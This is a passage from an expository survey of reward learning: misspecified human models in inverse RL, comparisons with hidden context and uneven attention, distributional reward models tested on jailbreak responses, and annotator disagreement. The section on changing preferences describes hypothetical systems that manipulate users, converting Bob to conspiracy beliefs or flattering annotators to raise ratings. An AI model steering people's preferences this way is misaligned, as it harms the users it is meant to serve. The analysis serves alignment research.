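The experiments were more encouraging than these figures. In three small grids, the learner inferred the value of a distant goal from the behaviour of a simulated person who could also stop at a nearer square worth 1 point. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were too short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward, which grew less than proportionally as the model got worse.

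The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.

The researchers then collected flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a neural network to imitate all 10 and used it to simulate a person. The learner at first assumed that this person flew near-optimally, and the researchers gradually mixed the network into the learner's model of the person. As that model improved, the error in the learned reward fell without sudden jumps.

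This is good evidence that small errors aren't always catastrophic, but the tests were easy. The learner had to infer only one unknown number, so there were few ways for a wrong explanation to fit. The researchers also improved the human model by blending in the correct answer, whereas a psychologist who refines a model may fix one bias and leave another in place. As the earlier example of tea and coffee drinkers showed, a model that predicts behaviour better can still infer goals less accurately. The theorem allows this, because the maximum possible error can fall without the actual error falling.

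### When a slightly wrong discount factor matters

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that the distance between two reward functions' parameters is a poor measure of how much the resulting behaviour differs. Doubling every reward can change the parameters greatly without changing which behaviour is best, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, even though the two rank behaviours in opposite order. They also point out that the data rarely single out one best-fitting reward function, although Hong and colleagues assume they do.

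That ambiguity can turn a tiny modelling error into a large mistake. Suppose a person earns 990 points for entering a room, then loses 10 for each further step inside and 1,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, her rewards cancel out. If she enters and leaves on the next step, she gains 990 and then loses 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. Staying longer makes no difference. She will therefore behave as if the room had no rewards, and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't tell from her behaviour whether the rewards exist.

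If her real discount factor is 0.98, the two reward functions are no longer equivalent. Going in and straight out again earns 990 − 980 = 10 points. If everything else in the task is worth about 1 point, an agent trained with the room's rewards and the correct discount factor will keep going in and out. With rewards ten times as large, a discount error of only 0.001 would have the same effect.

Errors about the environment have a similar effect. Suppose an action leads left or right, and the learner's model gives each outcome a 50 per cent chance. The learner can't distinguish a reward of 0 for both outcomes from a reward of 100 for left and −100 for right, because both average 0. If the true chances are 51 per cent for left and 49 per cent for right, the action is worth 0 points under the first reward function and 2 under the second.

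The difference between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to 1. Two functions that differ by 0.5 are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that under all three standard models of the person, if the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee that its reward function differs from the true one by less than 0.5.

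Small changes in behaviour can provably reverse the learned ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 points picks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. A bias that shifts choices by half a percentage point can therefore make one look like the other. This may not matter if the person values the options almost equally, but it matters a great deal if she cares strongly about the difference and finds it hard to see.

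The theorems describe what a learner can't rule out, which may be very different from what it usually infers. A learner that favours small rewards would be unlikely to infer a reward of 990 points for entering a room. Limiting the hypothesis space can also help, provided it still contains the true reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal if only a single transition earns any reward.

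Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a single reward function fits the data best. Their optimism is justified when the engineer has good reason to believe that only a few simple reward functions are possible. For a flexible neural network trained on one person's behaviour, the pessimistic theorems are the better guide to what anyone can guarantee.

### A short-sighted person

A bias that the learner understands can make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) demonstrates this in a small icy grid with a hole and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4 points, and the learner doesn't know whether the smaller one is worth 1 point or nothing. A perfectly rational person walks around the hole to the larger reward in either case, so the learner can't infer the value of the smaller one from her route. A person who looks only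 five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 point, and the learner can then infer its value.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where the learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, and otherwise merged between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four reward functions. When the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned, it gave the correct reward function a typical probability of 50 per cent for the three-step driver, but only 25 per cent, no better than guessing, for the seven-step driver.

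The advantage depends on the learner knowing about the bias. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 point and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. A person who doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the distant reward will choose the near one whatever the distant one is worth. If the learner knows this, it still gives a 50 per cent probability to the distant reward being worth 4 after seeing her choice. If it instead assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, under which she would rarely pass up 4 points for 1, that probability drops to 9 per cent. The probability it gives to the true value, taken as a geometric mean over the two possibilities, is then 28 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it had ignored her choice.

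Chan and colleagues tested several biases, including optimism, overconfidence about controlling chance events, and forms of short-sightedness, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew the person's bias, every type except a model of how people perceive gains and losses could, at some strength, make behavior more informative about the reward than perfect rationality would. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inference suffered much more than it varied between correctly modelled biases, and it could end up with worse beliefs than it started with.

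A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually still did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor. So engineers have reason to model a known bias even if they can't measure it exactly.

The people in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers gave each one a single bias. Chan and colleagues explain that testing with real people is difficult because, to score the learner, researchers would need to know what people really want, and any method of finding out already makes assumptions about their biases.

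### Learning the bias from known rewards

A learner could estimate the bias instead of assuming one if it had extra information to separate how the person plans from their reward function. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with two algorithms in a 2019 paper, *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference*. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), one of them uses tasks with known reward functions to train a neural network that predicts how a demonstrator will behave. For a new task, the algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes the network's prediction match what the demonstrator did.

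The known rewards supply the missing information. If the learner is given that a square is worth 10 points to someone, and the data show her heading straight for it, the learner can rule out that she plans as badly as possible. But Chan and colleagues report that this approach had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality, and that Shah's group blamed the network for being less dependable than exact planning. Hong and colleagues add that learning biases from similar tasks without any prior knowledge proved difficult in the 2019 paper.

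Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, again using examples with known rewards. They tested it on the 2019 benchmark, a set of small grids with six kinds of biased demonstrator. The network recovered nearly all of the available reward and did at least as well as the older algorithm for every kind of demonstrator.

The method can learn even when the demonstrator doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and take it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, like a person pointing. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal, an agent trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true rewards and 0 or less for methods that imitated the demonstrator. The method also worked when the demonstrator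 always reached for the wrong place, as long as each wrong place corresponded to one goal.

With unlimited data, the method provably approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. For the harder task, it needed 1,280 practice tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a test where the arm circled a wrong position, cutting this to 80 practice tasks and 100 labelled states reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

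The demonstrations must also come from the same source in training and in use. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where the true rewards are available too. For real people, researchers could assign the rewards, but then the goals wouldn't be people's own, as in the delivery game. Asking people what they want would avoid that problem, but their answers may be biased as well.

### People who are still learning

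People stop making some errors with practice. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer could infer from her choices without seeing how much she enjoyed each film. The answer depends on how she learns.

In the first case, the only assumption is that her average loss, compared with always choosing her favourite genre, shrinks to zero. This makes her a no-regret learner, in the online-learning sense of "regret". The observer can then do almost as well as she does by always recommending the genre she chose most recently, but it can't learn much else. If she watches only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether she dislikes everything else or enjoys all genres equally.

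In the second case, she chooses by the Boltzmann formula throughout, and her estimates of how much she likes each genre become accurate over time. Here we can infer how much more she likes one genre than another from how often she chooses each. If she settles on thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 and documentaries 10, and β is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as she watches more films. If her total estimation error grows with the square root of the number of choices, a hundred times as many choices reduce the average error per choice to a tenth.

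The extra information here is the rule by which the person chooses and the assumption that she eventually knows what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and they acknowledge that people with limited reasoning ability may never reach perfect estimates of what they like. For example, if a viewer always overrates films with familiar actors, watching her for longer won't remove the error.

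### Comparisons made with limited attention

Annotators may also fail to notice what is good or bad about a response. Xing models this by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of A over B = pull towards A + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

The pull covers habits such as favouring familiar formats, and both the pull and the attention can differ from pair to pair. The rewards are those annotators would assign after careful thought. Suppose there is no pull and people choose A 57 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.3. A's reward may be only 0.3 higher than B's, with annotators giving the difference their full attention. Or A's reward may be 3 points higher because B contains a subtle but serious mistake, and annotators give the difference only a tenth of their attention. A standard reward model estimates a gap of 0.3 in both cases.

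If attention is the same for every pair, the only effect is to shrink all the rewards, as with a wrong noise level. Uneven attention can change the ranking. In the following example, A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |

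The majority is right about every pair. But if all three pairs come up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit scores B about 0.1 higher than A, because B wins more comparisons in total. The log-odds also fail the cycle condition, so no set of scores fits them exactly.

Xing found a larger cyclic pattern than chance would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Uneven attention could produce this pattern, but so could pooling votes from different people.

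Xing proves that more comparisons of the same kind can't, in general, separate reward, attention and pull. Even when there is no pull and the goal is only to learn which of two responses is better, the number of comparisons required grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many.

Measurements other than choices can help. In a dataset of perceptual judgements that recorded response times and eye movements, response times gave information that a single choice didn't about the size of the gap between the options. Where people looked acted like a bias towards one option. Nobody has yet shown that these signals work as well for long chatbot responses, which take time to read whatever their quality.

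The more direct solution is to increase annotators' attention where it is low. Xing argues that choosing questions more cleverly can't replace this. If annotators had help checking the facts in a response, they might notice the mistake that made it 3 points worse, and their choices would then show how much the mistake mattered to them.

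## Preferences that depend on context

Even a fully attentive person may choose A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. This has three common causes, and adding the context to the reward function's inputs would help more with some than with others.

A person may choose differently because her circumstances have changed, even though her preference has stayed the same. For example, someone who takes an umbrella in the rain and sunglasses in the sun wants to be comfortable on both days. A reward function that takes the weather as an input can represent her choices, and an agent could safely use it to pack her bag.

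A person's answer may change because the question is worded differently. A patient might accept an operation after hearing that 90 per cent of people survive it, and refuse the same operation after hearing that 10 per cent die. A reward function can reproduce both answers if it takes the wording as an input. But it then gives the same operation two different rewards, so an agent that maximises it can get more reward by changing how it describes the operation. Choices can also depend on which other options are on offer. A reward function that takes those options as inputs can fit any set of answers, but it can't predict a new one.

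Preferences can change because the person changes. Someone who hated opera at 20 may love it at 50. A reward function can represent what she wanted at each time if it takes her age or state of mind as an input. But this doesn't determine which of those preferences should guide an agent whose actions affect what she comes to like.

### What comparisons favour when the context is missing

In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values option A at 1. She values option B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and at 0 in the rest. If the learner's data don't record which case applies, they show only that she prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those data therefore scores A about 0.41 higher than B.

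An agent trained on the fitted scores will always choose A and receive 1, even though B is worth 4 on average by her own valuations. An agent that could see the context would average 4.6 by choosing B in 40 per cent of cases and A in the rest.

The evaluator made no mistakes that would let the learner infer how strong her preferences are. Her answers show how often B is better, but not by how much. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to behaviour with a high median value rather than a high average, and B's median value is 0.

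### A hidden election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general result. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but is absent from the data given to the reward model. This might be the day of the week, the criterion an annotator had in mind, a momentary lapse of judgement, or the annotator's identity, which the next section discusses.

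With hidden context, the Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks options by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, an option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against each option in the set, with a comparison against itself counted as a half. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, and a learner that can give each option any score.

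The proof uses the fact that the loss is lowest when each option's total predicted wins across all opponents equal its actual wins. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so the option that wins more in total must have the higher score. This is also why uneven attention, discussed in the previous section, could put the second-best response on top.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use three options to show how far this can depart from average value. Their example is purely numerical, but it can be pictured as a choice of outing that depends on weather the learner doesn't see. A picnic is worth 10 on the 60 per cent of days that are dry and 0 on wet ones. A museum is worth 3, except on the wettest 10 per cent of days, when it is crowded and worth 1. Staying at home is always worth 2.

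| Outing | Average value | Wins against picnic | Wins against museum | Wins against home | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Museum | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Home | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

In every pair, the option with the higher average value wins most of the time. Yet the fitted model scores the museum about 0.15 above the picnic, because the museum beats staying at home so reliably. If the engineers had never asked about staying at home, the model would have scored the picnic 0.41 above the museum.

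Borda count uses an option's rank in each context and ignores how far apart the options are in value. A picnic worth 4 on dry days would have the same Borda count as one worth 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since a system that gave full weight to extreme values might serve whoever held the most extreme preferences.

The fitted reward function ranks options by average value if the hidden context changes each option's value independently and to the same degree, as random lapses of judgement might. Weather doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the value of a picnic by 10 points but doesn't affect the value of staying at home.

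A better algorithm can't solve the problem with the same data. Suppose A is always worth 0 points, and B is worth 3 points half the time and −1 otherwise. B is better by 1 point on average. If B were instead worth 1 point half the time and −3 otherwise, it would be worse by 1 point on average. People would choose each option half the time in both cases, so any algorithm trained only on these comparisons must rank the options incorrectly in at least one case.

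Numerical ratings would distinguish them, and a standard regression on ratings recovers average values. But Casper and colleagues report that people find ratings harder to give than comparisons, that annotators use the scale inconsistently, and that the order of the examples affects the ratings.

### Scores with a spread

A learner that can't recover the hidden context may still be able to detect it. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for this purpose, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a normal distribution with its own mean and spread (standard deviation), and

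P(person picks A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement between contexts, so it needn't shrink as the data grow.

To test the method, the researchers used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward model didn't specify which criterion applied, but the model could initially infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotators, its labels matched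 theirs 63 per cent of the time.

They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and showed them 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
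| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, judged by its mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, judged by their mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, judged by their 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful answers tended to be helpful, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and the models learned a wide spread of scores for these answers. Judging a response by the 1st percentile of its scores penalises a wide spread. Without this cautious rule, the new models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

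The method also detected the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. For the normal version, the share was 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves and 0.53 on the combined data. For the other version, it fell from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. An engineer with a single mixed dataset would have trouble interpreting the figure, because 0.53 indicates hidden context in the normal version but little of it in the other.

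The experiment tested the reward models' rankings but did not train a chatbot on them. The cautious rule also suits this particular conflict because the bad context involves real harm. In the example from Casper and colleagues, B's 1st percentile is 0 and A's is 1, so the rule would again choose A and never suggest a picnic.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, a 2024 paper, treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives instead of using a single score. Its method searches for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off.

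### Two anchor questions

A learned spread is useful only if it is correct, and comparisons alone don't guarantee this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that, for the normal version, the predicted choices stay the same if you add a constant to every mean or multiply every mean and every spread by the same positive number.

Neither change affects which response scores highest. A more serious ambiguity arises when each prompt has only one pair of responses, as is common. Suppose people prefer A to B 76 per cent of the time. A's mean score could be 1 point higher than B's, with a standard deviation of 1.4 for A and 0.1 for B, or the standard deviations could be swapped. Both possibilities fit the 76 per cent figure equally well, but if responses are judged by their 1st percentile, B is better in the first case and A in the second.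 Evidence about which case is right has to come from similar responses to other prompts.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra questions about each response on its own: does it clear a low bar, and does it clear a high one? The bars, which they call anchors, have fixed positions on the reward scale. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the response clears the low and high bars, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, then

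spread = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low bar + spread × z₁.

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. A response that clears the low bar 84 per cent of the time and the high bar 50 per cent has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69 per cent of the time and the high bar still 50 per cent, the mean stays at 1 but the spread is 2.

In simulations, the method recovered both quantities. Fang and colleagues report that it also beat the alternatives on four datasets with divided judgements, in tests of the reward model and when they used the model to train a chatbot or select its responses. But existing datasets rarely contain answers to anchor questions, so the researchers generated the answers from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. The bars are therefore set on those models' scales, and any bias in the models carries over to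 the bars.

The formulas also assume a normal distribution. Option B from the earlier example, worth either 10 or 0, would clear a bar at 2 and a bar at 5 in the same 40 per cent of cases, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula for the spread divides by zero.

### Supplying the context

All these methods work around missing information. When engineers can obtain the context, it is simpler to give it to the reward model. For a chatbot, the context can be text added to the prompt and response. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) includes written user profiles for this purpose. One describes somebody who values precise, practical answers and dislikes conjecture and padding. A reward model that receives each user's profile can give a whimsical answer a low score for this user and a high one for somebody else.

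*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites the Borda count theorem as a reason to build context into a model of how people would allocate humanitarian aid. The model has eight sets of weights for seven ethical criteria and mixes them according to information about the participant. So far Nowak has trained it only on simulated participants. It perfectly recovered the ranking of the criteria built into the simulation but only partly recovered the built-in groups of participants, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 is a perfect match.

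Adding context to the input makes the reward function larger, and the learner may need many more comparisons to fit it. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) reduce that number by separating what a person wants from how much each feature matters in the current context. A kitchen robot can pass right over a cold stove but should keep well away from a hot one. The person's concern for safety is the same in both cases, and only the importance of distance from the stove changes.

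Their method replaces each feature with a calibrated feature, a number between 0 and 1 that the robot computes from the original feature and the rest of the state. Suppose 1 means that the robot is as careful around the stove as it needs to be. Passing close by might score 1 when the stove is off and 0.2 when it is on high, while a detour scores 1 in both cases but loses 1 point for the extra time. If the person gives the stove a weight of 3, the close path is better when the stove is off, by 3 points to 2, and the detour is better when it is hot, by 2 points to 0.6. For someone in a hurry who gives the stove a weight of 1, the close path is better even when the stove is hot, by 0.2 points to 0. The calibrated feature is the same for both people, so the robot only has to learn new weights for each person.

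To learn the calibrated feature, the robot shows the person two states and asks her in which one it better respects a particular feature, regardless of which state she prefers overall. She can also say that they are equal, which teaches the robot when the feature doesn't matter. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil. How much each feature mattered depended on the block's weight, the cup's fullness, the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat. The robot wasn't told in advance which of the 23 numbers describing the state made up the context. With a tenth as many preference comparisons, the method matched the accuracy of a baseline that learned a shared representation from many tasks. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15 per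 cent better. These counts leave out the questions used beforehand to learn the features. The simulated people also had reward functions of exactly the form the method assumes.

In a study, 12 participants were able to answer the new questions and teach the robot their own contextual preferences. This is useful evidence because judging one feature in isolation is an unusual task. The participants also disagreed about how context should affect the features, which limits the reuse of calibrated features. A robot can keep its calibrated features when one person's priorities change, but it may need to learn them again for the next person.

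### Estimating how much the record leaves out

Neither approach helps with existing records if nobody wrote the context down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. A standard learner using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would infer that B is worth 1.10 points more than A for every patient, and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. An agent trained on this reward function would give everyone treatment B.

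Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the doctors were nearly always right, and estimate how much information must be missing from the records for that to be true. Their method first fits one reward function to all the records. It then keeps that function fixed and adjusts the rewards for each patient, by as little as possible, to make the recorded treatments look close to optimal. The total size of these adjustments is the estimate of how much information is missing. An adjustment that explains several decisions about the same patient is counted only once.

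The researchers tested this approach on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. The adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of relevant information removed and barely changed when the removed information was unimportant. They also separated records by the hidden context behind the decisions.

The method can't reconstruct the missing blood pressures, so it is mainly useful as a warning. A large estimate would be a reason for a hospital to collect better data before training anything on the records. The method also depends entirely on trusting the experts. If a quarter of the doctors really were making mistakes, it would attribute those mistakes to missing information, which is the opposite of the standard learner's error.

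### Whose reward counts when a person changes

Even a record of every relevant fact would not settle what to do for a person whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to forget all that and order fast food, the assistant knows what she wanted both times, but not which request it should follow.

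The problem is harder when the system can cause the change. In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. At first he rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. If the system adds up Bob's rating of each action at the time, showing him conspiracy theories three times gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

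Adding Bob's state of mind to the inputs of the reward function produces exactly this sum. It looks like a neutral way to supply context, but it amounts to a decision that the self of the moment should judge each action, and it rewards the system for changing him into someone easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others:

| Who judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
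|---|---|
| The self at each moment | The system gains by changing the person |
| The final self | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The initial self | The system may lock in old views |
| The selves the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| The self at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
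| The self at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system overlooks later harm and is less capable |
| One self chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every self the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A system that serves a person's initial self has no direct reason to manipulate their later preferences, but it can keep pushing them toward something they have come to hate. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial self encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, at −10 points for every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

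Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change somebody's mind, but it will offer clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Planning further ahead lets the system account for that loss, but also makes the slow campaign possible. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible preference change, a system that judges each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will cause the change if the new preferences give a higher long-run average reward and the system plans far enough ahead.

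They suggest that existing methods already make these choices implicitly. Recommender systems that count clicks serve a person's preferences at that moment. Chatbot training resembles serving a person's final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. This is an interpretation of the methods, and the examples are small and invented, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

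The sums also require Bob's ratings from before and after his conversion to be on the same scale, which comparisons don't ensure. If conversion made Bob's answers more consistent without making him care more, a Bradley-Terry learner would still give his later preferences more weight in the sums.

But better measurement wouldn't identify the right objective. The same rewards could apply to a man who hates exercise until an assistant talks him into it, and who then never wants to stop. Many people would approve of that influence but object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not determine which self's preferences should count. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without settling that question.

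Alice's first request was about her future preferences. The model that Carroll and colleagues use can express such a wish only indirectly, so they propose letting reward functions score the change from one set of preferences to another. An assistant could then represent her wish not to be talked out of healthy eating, even by herself. It would still need a rule for whether she may cancel that wish when she asks for fast food.

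## Preferences that differ from person to person

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones. A reward function can represent either preference. But if the comparisons don't record who made them, the user's identity is hidden context, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives short and long answers the same score. With uneven groups and more options, the fit ranks the options by their Borda count across the whole population, and that ranking may not match any one person's. How to combine different people's preferences into one decision is a separate question. *The Sign Estimator* reports that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

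### How much disagreement is personal

In 2023, Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent from early work on language models. Two people tossing coins would agree 50 per cent of the time, so annotators clearly had something in common, but the rates don't show why they disagreed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis that often traced disagreement to vague tasks, response style and refusals, not just to annotators' mistakes.

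They then ask what data would separate lasting differences between people from noise. Consider three populations that each choose response A over response B half the time:

| Population | Share choosing A | Same person gives the same answer twice | Share declining to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want A, half always want B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
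| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If people's answers waver, an engineer should collect more of them to average out the noise. If people consistently disagree with each other, the engineer should train personal reward models, and if they have no preference, the engineer should ask a better question. The engineer can't tell which response is right from anonymous forced choices.

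To measure the lasting part, record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Each person has an average answer that she would approach if someone asked her the same question many times. Persistent disagreement is the variance of these averages across people. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way to the same degree, and 1 if half always choose A and half always choose B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

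persistent disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with herself).

The proof multiplies pairs of answers, which gives +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. For two different people, the expected product is the square of the population's average answer. For one person who answers twice, it is the square of that person's average answer, averaged over the population. The second quantity minus the first is the variance of people's average answers.

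Suppose two annotators disagree 30 per cent of the time. If each also reverses her own answer 30 per cent of the time when asked the same question again, none of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. If each reverses her answer only 10 per cent of the time, lasting differences account for 20 of the 30 percentage points, or two thirds of the disagreement.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know her leaning. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, a passing whim will look like a lasting preference, so researchers would need to leave time between the questions. Lasting differences between annotators can also have causes other than preference. One annotator may misread the same kind of question every time, or try harder than another to teach the system.

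Saravanan and colleagues tested their formula only on synthetic data. The formula needs two rates, and agreement between different annotators supplies only one of them. Measuring the other separately for each question could be expensive. Their guarantee requires about 3,800 pairs of repeated answers and 15,000 single ones to sort one question into the right row of the table with 95 per cent confidence, when the quantities are 0.2 away from the chosen cut-offs. But an engineer can average the gap between the two rates over many questions, so repeating a sample of comparisons could give a useful estimate for a whole dataset.

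### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

Knowing that people differ doesn't reveal what each of them wants. Imagine two towns whose residents rank three options and never make mistakes:

| | Town X | Town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Half the residents rank | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| The other half rank | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| Share preferring A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Share preferring B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Share preferring A to C | 50% | 50% |
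| Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers | B to C | C to B |
| Residents' favourites | A and C | B and C |

If each resident answers one question anonymously, the pooled answers are the same in both towns, however many residents take part. A company that wanted to offer each resident their favourite wouldn't know from these answers whether to stock A or B alongside C.

Collecting two answers from each resident solves the problem. In Town X, residents who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, while in Town Y, those who prefer A to B prefer C to B. The data need only a code that links each resident's two answers, not the resident's name. Asking each resident to pick a favourite from all three options would also work, because nobody in Town X picks B and nobody in Town Y picks A.

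*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no method in a broad class can reliably estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person, even with unlimited data. This class includes the standard way of fitting reward models.

### What full rankings reveal

A full ranking contains more information than one comparison. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks a favourite with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks again from what remains. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models divides the population into types, each with its own scores and share of the population.

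Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove three results about when rankings determine the types' scores and shares:

- If there are k types and no more than 2k − 1 options, the mixture is not identifiable. Three options aren't enough for two types, and five aren't enough for three types.
- With two types, four or more options are enough. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the limit in the first result is also exact for larger numbers of types.
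- With m options, where m is at least 6, the mixture is "generically" identifiable if the number of types is at most the factorial of (m − 2)/2, rounded down before taking the factorial. Generically means that exceptions exist but make up a vanishing fraction of all possible mixtures. With eight options, this covers up to six types, although exceptions are certain to exist from five types onwards.

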